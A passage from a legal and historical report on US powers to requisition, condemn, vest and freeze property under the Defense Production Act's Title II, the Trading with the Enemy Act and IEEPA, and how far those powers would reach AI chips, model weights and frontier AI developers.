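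The President also set the compensation, based on the property's value when he took it. An owner who thought the amount too low received 75 percent of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. If the President valued the press at $400,000 and a court later valued it at $600,000, the owner would get $300,000 at first and another $300,000 after the suit. The naval law of 1917 would have paid only $200,000 at first.

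The government could sell the press once the need for it had passed. It had to give the former owner a chance to buy the press back, but only "to the extent feasible and practicable". The President had a firmer duty to return land and buildings if the original owner wanted them and paid their fair value. Three appraisers settled any dispute over the price.

Title II contained no criminal penalty, and the fines and prison terms for disobeying Title I orders did not apply to it. So if an owner refused to hand over property, the government would have had to seek a court order.

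### Condemnation

The 1950 text mentioned "facilities" and had rules for returning real property, so the President could apparently requisition a whole factory without going to court. Congress changed this within a year, and its official compilation of *The Defense Production Act* dates the condemnation power to July 31, 1951. In a statement held by the Truman Library, President Truman said he signed the amendments "reluctantly" and criticized them for weakening price controls.

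From then on the President could take real property only through condemnation. The amended section 201(b) let him start a condemnation case to acquire or temporarily use any real property he deemed necessary for national defense, along with the personal property on the site. He did not have to make the findings required for a requisition, but the government had to try to negotiate a purchase unless he judged that the resulting delay would be harmful.

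The owner could normally stay until the court's final judgment. To get possession sooner, the government had to file a "declaration of taking" under a 1931 law and deposit its estimate of the compensation with the court. Title then passed to the United States, and the court could set a date for the owner to leave. The owner could draw at least 75 percent of the deposit while the court worked out the full amount.

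An official therefore had to meet stricter conditions to requisition a machine than to condemn a factory, but could requisition the machine without going to court, while condemnation required a judge and enough money for the deposit.

### The laws of 1941 and 1942

The requisition power closely followed *Public Law 274*, which Congress passed on October 16, 1941, seven weeks before Pearl Harbor. That law required almost the same three findings, but it also barred the government from taking machinery that an operating business was using and needed. Congress left this protection out in 1950, so a manufacturer could lose a machine in the middle of a production run. The 1941 law covered only "military or naval" equipment and supplies, along with what was necessary to make or run them, and it required a report to Congress at least every six months. But it initially paid a dissatisfied owner only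 half of the government's valuation.

The condemnation power resembled Title II of the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the government occupy land as soon as it had filed its case. According to the opinion in *United States v. Parcel of Land With Improvements Thereon*, a 1951 federal district court case, Attorney General Francis Biddle argued for that law by telling a House committee that the government needed express authority to take possession before a condemnation case was over. At the time, only the Secretary of War had it. The 1951 version was stricter, requiring the declaration and the deposit before the government could take possession.

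### How much the government used Title II

It is hard to say how often officials used these powers. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army history of the Act by Bell, lists requisition among the broad powers Congress gave Truman, but there seems to be no readily available count of requisitions comparable to Justice Frankfurter's tables of plant seizures. Title II is best known today for a dispute in which the government chose not to use it. This suggests that officials rarely used it, but the evidence is weak because the requisition of a single machine would have attracted little attention.

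Requisitions were likely to be rare because the government had easier ways to get what it needed. A priority order could usually get the Air Force its landing gear without taking the press, so nobody had to sue over the press's value. The Act also let the government install its own equipment in private plants and lend companies money to expand. Because Title II required officials to try every other means first, they would have turned to requisition only after these methods had failed. An owner who knew that requisition came next also had a reason to agree to a lease, and a count of requisitions would not include threats that succeeded in this way.

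### Was condemnation too slow for the steel dispute?

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the 1952 steel case, the government told the courts that section 201(b) was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". Requisition would not have solved the problem, because the government could have used it to take stocks of finished steel but not the mills.

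For a single mill, the claim looks weak. Government lawyers could have drafted a declaration of taking within days, asked only for temporary use of the mill, and deposited the estimated rent. They could have skipped negotiations on the ground that delay would harm national defense. Even Chief Justice Vinson, who dissented in Truman's favor, wrote that the Act allowed the President to condemn real property "needed without delay in the defense effort".

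Truman wanted to seize most of the steel industry. To do so by condemnation, the government would have had to file cases in every federal district that contained a mill, each with a description and plan of the property and an estimate of its value. It would also have needed enough money for all the deposits, and a judge in each district would have had to set the date for possession. All this was probably impossible in the four days between the union's April 4 strike notice and Truman's order.

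But the government had known about the danger since the union first gave notice of a strike on December 18, sixteen weeks before the seizure. Officials might have worried that preparing to take the mills would disrupt mediation, but they could have prepared the condemnation papers quietly. They could also have filed them after April 8, while they held the mills and the companies' lawsuit was in the courts. The need to act within hours explains why Truman did not start with condemnation, but not why he never turned to it in the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled.

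The Constitution would probably have allowed the government to condemn the mills. Justice Douglas, who voted against Truman, had "no doubt" that the government could condemn a plant to promote industrial peace, so long as it paid. If the strike had come a year earlier, in April 1951, Truman might not have needed a court. He could have tried to requisition the use of the mills under the Act's original text, although the companies would surely have argued that he had not exhausted other means.

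### Lapse and repeal

Title II expired on June 30, 1953, about four weeks before the Korean armistice, when the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* extended most of Titles I, III and VII for two years but not Title II. Congress did not explain the choice in the law, but a change in its statement of policy may help explain it. In 1950 Congress had declared that normal civilian production "must be curtailed and redirected", but in 1953 it said only that mobilization still required "some diversion" of materials and facilities. Congress had already let wage and price controls expire in April, so it was probably giving up the harshest wartime measures and keeping the ones it expected to need in a long Cold War.

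Title II remained in the Act for 56 years after it lapsed. Congress repealed it on September 30, 2009, in the *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2009*, together with the expired titles on prices, labor disputes and credit. The repeal appears to have been a cleanup of expired provisions rather than a new decision about requisition. Congress did not remove Title II from the Act's table of contents, where it still appears.

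Before the repeal in 2009, Congress could have revived the power by changing an expiry date. It would now have to re-enact the provision, which would at least give it a chance to update the wording.

Congress has kept a narrower power of this kind for nuclear technology. Under 42 U.S.C. 2063, the government can requisition or condemn any interest in a facility that produces "special nuclear materials", such as plutonium, if it pays just compensation. The section doesn't require a war, an emergency or a failed negotiation. Congress defined the power by what a facility makes, so it doesn't depend on whether a reactor counts as "equipment".

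### What a revived Title II would add for AI developers

If Congress reenacted Title II as it stood in 1952, it would be most useful for seizing compute. If a cloud company owned 50,000 AI chips and rented them to a frontier AI developer, the government could take the chips from the cloud company. It would not need a default on an order, as it does under Section 18, or have to wait sixty days. Unlike an allocation under Title I, a requisition could make the government the chips' permanent owner.

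At $40,000 each, the chips alone would be worth $2 billion, and if the cloud company disputed that figure, the government would have to pay $1.5 billion promptly. The government would also have to show that it had no other source of supply, so the requisition would be hard to defend if another cloud company offered equivalent chips at a fair price.

Condemnation might be easier, even though it required a court, because it had no such condition. The government could condemn the data center and take the servers along with the building. If it took only temporary use, it could deposit a year's estimated rent instead of the full price.

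Model weights fit the text less clearly. A court might limit "equipment" and "supplies" to physical things, just as it might limit "articles" in Section 18. The weights of a model that steers a drone could plausibly be a "component part" of the drone, but the weights of a general-purpose model that answers questions for Pentagon analysts are harder to describe that way.

The government's better argument would rely on "materials", which the 1950 Act defined to include "technical information, and processes". Weights and code are arguably technical information. But Title II covered materials only if they were necessary to make, service or operate the equipment, supplies or parts in question. Weights that run a missile-defense system would qualify on this reading. For the analysts' model, the government would have to argue that their computer system cannot operate without it, and the developer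 would reply that the computers work with a rival's model. Training code raises a similar difficulty, because it is used to make the model, and the government would first have to persuade the court that the model itself was a component part or a supply.

The findings would be harder to make if the government wanted to contain a dangerous model. Title II applied when national defense required the *use* of the property, and an official who wanted to lock the weights away would not need to use them. The official might say, perhaps truthfully, that the government needed them for safety testing or to build defenses against the model. But testing requires only a copy, and the developer would still have the original. Title II did not mention copies or require an owner to delete anything, presumably because a company that gave up a forging press no longer had it.

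The disposal rules would also work badly for weights. When the need ended, the government could sell requisitioned property on whatever terms the President thought appropriate. Unlike the former owner of a press, who could buy another, a developer whose weights were sold to a competitor could lose much of its advantage for good, even if it still had its own copy. The buyback rule would help little, since the developer would be paying to keep others from having something it already possessed.

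Title II covered only property, so officials could not have used it to requisition a trained team. They might have been able to use section 705 to question engineers under oath about a requisitioned system, but not to make them run it.

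## Taking enemy-owned companies and patents, 1917 to the 1960s

Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the government could keep enemy-owned property without paying for it, whereas Title II of the Defense Production Act required it to pay for whatever it took. The government also used the 1917 act to take things that Title II barely mentioned, including whole companies, patents, copyrights and contract rights. These seizures are the closest American precedents for taking a company's knowledge, but the government could make them only because the owners were foreign.

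### The Alien Property Custodian

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on October 6, 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. It let the President appoint an Alien Property Custodian to collect and manage enemy-owned property in the United States. The Act defined "enemy" largely by where an owner lived or did business, so a Belgian company in German-occupied Belgium could count as one.

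At first the Custodian had only the powers of a trustee. If a German firm owned a warehouse full of dyes in New Jersey, he could sell dyes about to spoil, but he generally had to keep the warehouse. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926) that this limit had sometimes worked to the enemy's profit. Congress removed the limit on March 28, 1918, and let the Custodian dispose of property "as though he were the absolute owner thereof".

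Congress amended the Act again a week before the armistice to confiscate all enemy-owned patents, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012), an economic study of the patent seizures. By February 1919 the first Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, was administering 27,274 trusts worth more than $500 million in total.

### The sale to the Chemical Foundation

Before the war the United States imported most of its dyes and many of its medicines from Germany, or made them under German patents. American companies built their own plants once the British blockade cut off imports, and Palmer wanted to protect those plants from German control after the war. He arranged to sell the patents to a new company, the Chemical Foundation, incorporated in Delaware in February 1919.

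People in the chemical and dye industries bought the Foundation's shares, but five trustees chosen under Palmer's direction held the voting rights. Dividends could not exceed 6 percent. The Foundation had to offer licences on equal terms to American citizens and American-controlled companies, and could not give any licensee exclusive rights.

The buyer and the seller were closely connected. Industry representatives helped the Custodian's staff list the patents to seize. Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian in March 1919, was also the Foundation's unpaid president, so he sold the patents on behalf of the government to a company he headed. There was no public auction. The Foundation paid $271,850 in all, and by 1921 it owned 4,764 patents, 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights. That comes to less than $60 a patent, even if the trademarks and copyrights were worth nothing. According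 to Moser and Voena, the Foundation collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, although it charged less than the market rate.

The government later sued to undo the sale, alleging that manufacturers had conspired to get the patents cheaply and keep a monopoly, and had deceived the President and the Custodian. The trial court found no conspiracy or fraud, an appeals court agreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale on October 11, 1926.

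The Court assumed that the price was far below the patents' value and would not have been just compensation to a non-enemy owner. The low price did not make the sale unlawful, because Congress could take enemy property without paying for it. The Court also did not apply the criminal law that barred officials from dealing with companies in which they had an interest, because Congress had written that law for peacetime and ordinary transactions. The President therefore had very wide discretion over the patents once the government owned them.

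### Could American firms use the patents?

The Foundation's licences made it possible to study what happens when a government opens up foreign inventions to domestic companies. Moser and Voena collected 128,953 American patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemicals. The Patent Office divided these classes into 7,248 narrow subclasses, and in 336 of them American firms had licensed at least one of 727 confiscated patents. (A later study summarized in the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* counts 1,246 licensed patents, so the exact total depends on which patents a researcher includes.)

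"Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act" compares the change in patenting by American inventors after 1918 in the 336 licensed subclasses with the change in unlicensed ones. New tariffs and better scientific training affected both groups, so they should not by themselves explain a difference between them. Licensed subclasses each gained about 0.15 extra American patents a year, while the average subclass had 0.62. The increase was between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the method, and the paper's summary figure is about 20 percent.

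Firms had taken most of their licences by 1922, but the increase in patents granted did not become statistically significant until 1927 and was strongest after 1931. The Patent Office usually took two or three years to grant a patent, so most of the extra inventions date from the end of the 1920s or later.

The main weakness of the study is that firms chose which patents to license, and they might have picked fields in which they already expected to do well. The evidence suggests the opposite, because Americans had produced only half of the earlier patents in the licensed subclasses, compared with 85 percent across all the subclasses where confiscated patents were available. When Moser and Voena used the patents available for licensing instead of those that firms chose, the results suggested that the main estimate was, if anything, too low. They also found no similar increase among French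 inventors, who could not use the licences.

The result also depends on how patents are counted. Many patents belong to several subclasses, and when each is counted only in its primary one, the increase falls to 8 percent and is no longer statistically significant, although the number of licences in a subclass still has a significant effect. The study also measures only new patents, so it does not show whether American firms could make the German products.

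On that question, the historical evidence that Moser and Voena collect is mostly discouraging:

- During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make cinchophen, a gout drug, by following a confiscated patent. He failed.
- The German company BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia in great detail but left out key facts about the catalysts. American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce it.
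- Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. It had the help of a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant, but it still struggled for several years.
- The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, and could not work out how to make 63 drugs. The government had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

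Winthrop's failure is the most telling because the company had the documents and the equipment but lacked people who had done the work. Du Pont's later record suggests that firms could acquire the missing know-how through practice. A licence held by Du Pont was associated with roughly four times as many new Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm. However, Du Pont may have chosen patents that suited its existing research, so the comparison does not establish that holding the licences led to the additional patents.

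### Section 5(b) and the vesting of any foreign property

Section 5(b) of the 1917 Act originally let the President regulate certain financial dealings with foreigners. In April 1940, when Germany invaded Norway and Denmark, President Roosevelt used it to block Norwegian and Danish property in the United States, prohibiting transactions without a Treasury licence so that Germany could not use the property. He later extended the freeze to most of continental Europe and to Japan.

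After Pearl Harbor, Congress went much further. The First War Powers Act of December 18, 1941, amended section 5(b) to let the President vest any property in which a foreign country or its nationals had an interest. The owner no longer had to be an enemy, so the power now covered a Swiss bank's shares in an American factory or a British inventor's patent. The government could use or sell what it took "in the interest of and for the benefit of the United States". The President could use this power during war or any national emergency he declared.

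Roosevelt limited how officials used this power. He set up a new Office of Alien Property Custodian in March 1942. In July he left cash and most securities under the Treasury's control and put the Custodian in charge of businesses, patents and ships. To take over a business whose foreign owners were not enemies, the Custodian had to certify that the national interest required it, but he could take title to any patent in which a foreigner had an interest.

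The Office of Alien Property Custodian's *Annual Report for the Period March 11, 1942, to June 30, 1943* counts 1,792 vesting orders. The Office had taken control of property worth an estimated $356 million, including roughly $125 million in enemy interests. It had also vested about 36,000 patents and 5,000 patent applications, to which it could not assign a value. It licensed enemy patents free of charge to any American firm, unless another American already held exclusive rights. It treated owners in German-occupied countries better, planning to charge reasonable royalties on their patents after the war.

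The first vesting order covered the contract rights, shares and patents that the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben held in ventures with Standard Oil companies, according to the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*. It also covered every patent in the name of some of those ventures. A foreign partner's interest could therefore expose a joint venture's own patents to seizure, even if an American company ran the venture.

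While his staff investigated who really owned a business, the Custodian could issue a supervisory order, which gave him control over its operations but left title with the owner. When he took over a company, he often kept its managers if he judged them loyal and competent. Replacing them was difficult because skilled people didn't want to leave secure jobs for a company that the government might soon sell.

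Some companies still did well in government hands. The government appointed the president of Schering, a New Jersey drug maker. Time reported that Schering's annual sales rose from $2.8 million in 1942 to $15.4 million, and that it was the second company to market cortisone. The government sold it for $29,131,960. Unlike the new owners of Bayer's machines, the government had a business that could keep making and developing drugs.

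### General Aniline and Film

The largest vested company was General Aniline and Film, a maker of dyes, chemicals and cameras. I.G. Farben had founded it in New York in 1929 under another name and placed it under the control of a Swiss holding company, later called Interhandel. The government vested almost all of General Aniline's shares on February 16 and April 24, 1942. It claimed Interhandel was a front for Farben, while Interhandel insisted it was Swiss and therefore neutral.

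The dispute outlasted the war by almost two decades. A Swiss review board ruled in 1948 that Interhandel was not under German control, but the State Department told Swiss diplomats that the ruling could not influence the American decision, according to a diplomatic document published by Dodis. Interhandel sued in Washington that October. The trial court ordered it to produce records from a Swiss bank and dismissed the case when it did not produce all of them. Interhandel argued that Swiss secrecy law made full disclosure a crime. On June 16, 1958, the Supreme Court revived the suit, holding that dismissal was too harsh when the company had been unable to comply.

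Switzerland had meanwhile taken the United States to the International Court of Justice. In March 1959 the court declined to hear the case because Interhandel had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts.

General Aniline kept growing under government control. Time reported in 1957 that the company had assets of $163 million and annual sales of $133 million. But the government could not sell it, because the Act required the government to keep disputed property until the owner's suit was over. In October 1962, Congress allowed a sale as long as the government held the proceeds until the dispute ended.

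The parties then settled, and no court ever decided who had really owned the company. According to *Settlement of Interhandel Case* (1964), they agreed to split equally the proceeds from the contested 89 percent of the vested shares. The government would keep everything from the other 11 percent, and Interhandel would pay it $23.9 million for taxes and other expenses. In March 1965 the Attorney General sold the company's common stock for more than $329 million. On those terms, the government would receive about $207 million and Interhandel a little over $120 million, before any payments to other claimants.

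### What owners could recover

The Constitution gives owners who are not enemies more protection. The government may seize property it mistakenly believes belongs to an enemy only if, in the Supreme Court's words, "adequate provision is made for a return in case of mistake". Section 9(a) of the 1917 Act made that provision by letting non-enemies sue for their property. In *Clark v. Uebersee Finanz-Korporation* (1947), the Supreme Court held that friendly foreigners could still use section 9(a), even though the 1941 amendment allowed the government to vest their property. The amendment let officials act quickly against suspected fronts, but it did not let them permanently keep a friendly owner's property without paying for it.

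Claimants had to prove that they were the real owners and had no enemy ties, which could be very hard. *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1971) concerned General Dyestuff, an American company that sold General Aniline's dyes. The Custodian vested General Dyestuff's stock in 1942, and the government later merged the company into General Aniline. General Dyestuff's former stockholders were American citizens, but the government argued that they had held their shares for Farben.

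For years, Farben or companies linked to it had options to buy the stock at $100 a share plus interest, and Farben's New York lawyers held the certificates. In the summer of 1939, a Farben company cancelled the options without payment, giving up the right to pay $600,000 for shares with a book value of more than $2.85 million. The stockholders also got their certificates back. Farben apparently hoped that trusted friends with no legal ties to it could keep their businesses out of government hands if war came.

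In 1971, after the government had sold General Aniline, the court ruled for the stockholders, who were claiming more than $22 million of the sale proceeds. Congress had passed a special law to let them sue after earlier settlements, and the trial had produced over 2,800 pages of testimony and more than 900 exhibits.

### What vesting would take from an AI developer

The laws for seizing enemy property would give the government little control over an American-owned frontier AI developer, even in wartime. If an investor from an enemy country held 10 percent of the developer's shares, the United States could take over that investor's votes and dividends, but not the other shares or the model weights. Since 1977, the government has not been able to newly invoke section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act in a peacetime emergency, even to take that much. The vesting power that Congress added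 to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 2001 is narrower than the one in section 5(b).

Suppose instead that a company from an enemy country owned an American subsidiary that stored model weights on servers in Virginia. The government could vest all the subsidiary's shares, replace its directors, and have the new directors order the staff to hand over the files. Vesting a company would be more useful than vesting its patents, because control of the company could give the government access to its secrets.

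When the Custodian seized a German patent, he took the legal right to stop others from using the invention in the United States. He did not need to find a hidden file, because the inventor had to publish a description to get the patent. Model weights are different because they are useful mainly when their owner keeps them secret. A vesting order could transfer legal title to them, but that would achieve little if officials could not find or decrypt the files. If the foreign parent had another copy abroad, it could go on using the model.

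A government that seized model weights would also run into the lack of know-how later than Winthrop did. German patents often gave poor descriptions of how to make a drug, and an American firm that had the patent still had to learn to make it. Weights already contain the trained model, so a government with enough compute and suitable software might have it running within days. The government would face problems like Winthrop's when it tried to train a better model without the people who had built the first.

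In both wars the government licensed seized patents to many American companies because it wanted the inventions used. Doing the same with an AI model seized as a threat would be dangerous, because it would create more copies to guard. It would also make a mistaken seizure impossible to reverse, whereas Interhandel could still settle for a share of the sale price after 22 years.

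## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

From 1941 to 1977 the Trading with the Enemy Act let the President take title to foreign-owned property in peacetime if he declared a national emergency. Congress then confined new uses of that Act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies. Under IEEPA the President can freeze foreign property and stop almost any dealing in it, but he can take title only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. IEEPA therefore gives the government strong power over an AI developer's foreign customers, investors and exports, but very little over its business at home.

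### What Congress kept and dropped in 1977

By the 1970s, Presidents had stretched section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 well beyond enemy property. Franklin Roosevelt cited it in 1933 to close American banks, and Richard Nixon's lawyers later relied on it to defend a tariff. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that congressional committees discovered the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years.

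Congress copied much of section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act into IEEPA. The House committee's report listed four powers that the new law left out: taking title to foreign property, regulating purely domestic transactions, regulating gold and silver, and seizing records. The first two matter most for AI. Suppose a Swiss bank owned shares in an American factory. In 1976 the President could have declared an emergency, taken title to the shares and sold them. By 1978 he could only have blocked transactions in them, and the bank would have kept its title.

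Congress also added procedural limits. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. He must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using IEEPA, report to it immediately when he does, and report again every six months. These limits have proved weak. Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, but after the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, it switched to a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

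### The threat, the verbs and the foreign interest

Under section 1701 of the U.S. Code chapter on *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the President can use the chapter's powers only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He must first declare a national emergency over that threat. A foreign government's campaign to steal model weights would probably qualify. An American model that escaped from an American data center would be much harder to describe as a foreign threat, at least until someone abroad used it.

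Section 1702, headed *Presidential authorities*, sets out the powers. The main clause lets the President investigate dealings in property, including its use, transfer and exportation, and block them during an investigation. He may also "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" them. Justice Elena Kagan has counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing, which make 99 possible actions. All of them apply only to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest".

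Most sanctions rely on the verbs "block" and "prohibit" in IEEPA. The verbs "direct and compel" go further, because they let the President order a company to act. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Iran, the government ordered American banks to hand over Iranian assets and nullified the court orders that American creditors had obtained against those assets. The Supreme Court upheld both steps under IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). However, the assets belonged to Iran, so the case does not show that the President can make an American company hand over its own property.

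The penalties are much heavier than those in Title I of the Defense Production Act. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A developer that sold $40 million of model access to a barred customer could owe $80 million. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Companies that comply in good faith are protected from lawsuits over what they did to comply.

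### Confiscation since 2001

Congress restored part of the vesting power six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The statute, as published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), lets the President confiscate property during "armed hostilities" involving the United States, or after a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the President determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attacks. Title then passes to the agency or person the President names, on terms the President sets, and the new holder can use or sell the property for the benefit of the United States.

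This power is much narrower than the 1941 power, which let the government vest a neutral Swiss company's shares. It also doesn't cover property that belongs to an American company. But the clause does not define "attacked", so after a destructive cyberattack by a foreign state, the President might claim the power to confiscate that state's shares in an American AI developer.

President George W. Bush used the power on March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. In Executive Order 13290, he found that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities and transferred to the Treasury the blocked American accounts of the Iraqi government, its central bank, two other banks and the state oil marketer. Contemporary reports generally put the money at about $1.7 billion, although the order gave no amount. Bush exempted diplomatic accounts, along with sums that people holding certain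 terrorism judgments had already moved to collect. He said the rest should be used to help the Iraqi people and pay for reconstruction. The accounts had been frozen since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, so the U.S. government had controlled the money for over twelve years without owning it.

The hostilities requirement mattered again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States froze Russian state assets but was not fighting Russia, and in April 2024 Congress passed a separate law allowing the government to confiscate the assets.

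The war with Iran in 2026 seems to meet the requirement, but there is no public sign of a confiscation order. On July 23 President Trump backed using frozen Iranian funds to pay for damage to shipping, according to GZH's *Irã alerta para resposta não pacífica por eventual apreensão de bens* (2026). The next day Iran's army said it had struck American military facilities in Jordan and Bahrain. Gulf News' *Bessent warns Iranian elites* reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to freeze the elites' houses and offshore accounts, and suggested the money might eventually go to the Iranian people or to victims of terrorism.

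The measures announced in November were still ordinary sanctions. Tulsa Today's *Iranian Regime Insiders Sanctioned* (2026) describes action against oil traders and their associates under two existing blocking orders. Blocked money remains available as a bargaining chip, which may be why the government has not confiscated it. Another possible reason is that much of Iran's frozen money is in foreign banks, and the confiscation clause covers only property subject to American jurisdiction.

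### The tariff ruling of 2026

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. He cited two emergencies, drug trafficking and trade deficits. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

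The government relied on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for all six Justices in the majority, answered that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not find any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The same clause of IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the clause partly unconstitutional. No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

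The government also argued that because IEEPA permits a complete ban on imports, it must also permit tariffs, which are milder. Roberts replied that tariffs differ in kind from a ban because they raise money for the Treasury. A power to take a drastic measure therefore doesn't always include the power to take measures that seem milder.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute to grant an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. He rejected an exception for emergency laws, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the text's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. Brett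 Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps.

Three justices accepted the major questions argument, two short of a majority. It could easily win more votes in a case about an American AI developer. The dissenters have accepted the doctrine in domestic cases, and Kavanaugh objected to it here mainly because tariffs concern foreign affairs. That objection would be weak if the President used IEEPA to run a company in San Francisco. Kagan's group might rule against the President without the doctrine, since no verb in the clause naturally means operating a business.

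The ruling is less of a threat to orders that stay close to the text. The majority described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and it declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. A ban on selling model access to a hostile government's agencies fits that description well. Officials would have more trouble arguing that a general word such as "regulate", or "allocate" in the Defense Production Act, lets them license all AI training. The larger the power and the less Congress said about it, the more likely some combination of these Justices would be to reject it.

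### An American developer with foreign ties

The executive branch has already used IEEPA to make AI policy. In August 2023 President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models. The Institute for Law & AI counts IEEPA among the more promising existing powers for overseeing frontier models.

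Suppose an American company trains its models in Texas. It sells access in 100 countries and runs copies of its model in a data center owned by an Emirati firm, and a foreign state's investment fund holds 8 percent of its shares. After declaring a suitable emergency, the President's position would be roughly this:

| Target | What IEEPA probably allows | What it probably does not allow |
|---|---|---|
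| Foreign customers | Barring access for a named company or a whole country | Setting the terms on which Americans use the model |
| The foreign data center | Barring new shipments of weights and ordering the developer to end its contract | Seizing the Emirati firm's building abroad |
| The foreign fund | Freezing its shares, votes and dividends | Taking title to the shares without hostilities or an attack |
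| Weights held in Texas | Barring their transfer to foreigners, if the informational-materials exception does not apply | Taking them for the government |
| Training in Texas | Barring work done for a foreign customer | Halting a run with no foreign participant |
| Management and staff | Requiring records about foreign dealings | Replacing executives or operating the company |

The developer could lose substantial revenue under the left-hand powers, and its managers might change their plans to avoid the loss. But a developer willing to give up its foreign business could continue training any model it chose.

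The President might try to get more control by blocking the developer itself. After September 2001 the government froze the assets of several American charities that it accused of funding terrorists abroad. A blocked company needs a Treasury licence for nearly every transaction, and the Treasury can attach conditions to a licence. If the government could block a developer, it could let the company pay its cloud bills only if the company paused a training run. This would give the Treasury considerable control without placing officials at the company. Whether this is lawful depends mostly on how much foreign interest the Act requires.

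### Is a minority foreign stake enough?

The fund's 8 percent stake is plainly foreign property, so the President can freeze the shares. The dispute would be over whether the stake also brings the developer's own property, including its weights, under IEEPA.

The government would point to the words "any interest". In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, reasoning that foreigners could have an interest in property that an American corporation legally owned. In *Kaufman v. Société Internationale* (1952), decided under the older Trading with the Enemy Act, the Supreme Court held that innocent shareholders of the Swiss company Interhandel had an interest in its vested assets in proportion to their stock. The Court was protecting shareholders from the government, but the government could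 argue that a shareholder's interest in corporate assets should also count when it gives the President power over those assets.

The developer would rely on the ordinary rule that shareholders own their shares and the company owns its property. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), in a dispute over foreign governments' immunity from suit. *Global Relief* is also easy to distinguish, because the charity in that case held money for the benefit of people abroad, while a developer holds its weights for its own business. Treasury practice helps the developer too, since the Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked only if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it. The fund's 8 percent would fall far short, though the Treasury could still try to name the developer itself in a blocking order.

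The developer's reading seems better. Foreigners own at least a few shares of almost every large listed American company, so the government's reading would turn IEEPA into a general power over American business. That would restore the control over domestic transactions that Congress deliberately dropped in 1977, the sort of result that troubled the Court in the tariff case. A developer that was 60 percent foreign-owned would have a much weaker argument.

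Even if the 8 percent were enough, one of the statute's verbs would still have to cover what the President wanted to do. He could more easily bar the developer from selling its weights than compel it to "transfer" them to the Pentagon. To defend a compelled transfer, the government would cite the 1981 order to the banks. The developer would reply that a compelled transfer for the government's own use amounts to vesting, which Congress now allows only against foreign owners involved in hostilities or attacks.

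### Are model weights informational materials?

IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994, after the Treasury had read it narrowly. The exception applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, tapes, artworks and news feeds.

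Under the broad reading, weights qualify for the exception because they are information stored in a file. Congress covered CD-ROMs in 1994 whatever their contents, and a developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download is publishing them in the ordinary sense of the word. Courts have also applied the exception to new technology. In late 2020, two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against the video app TikTok, partly because a ban would indirectly restrict the films, photographs and other material that its users shared.

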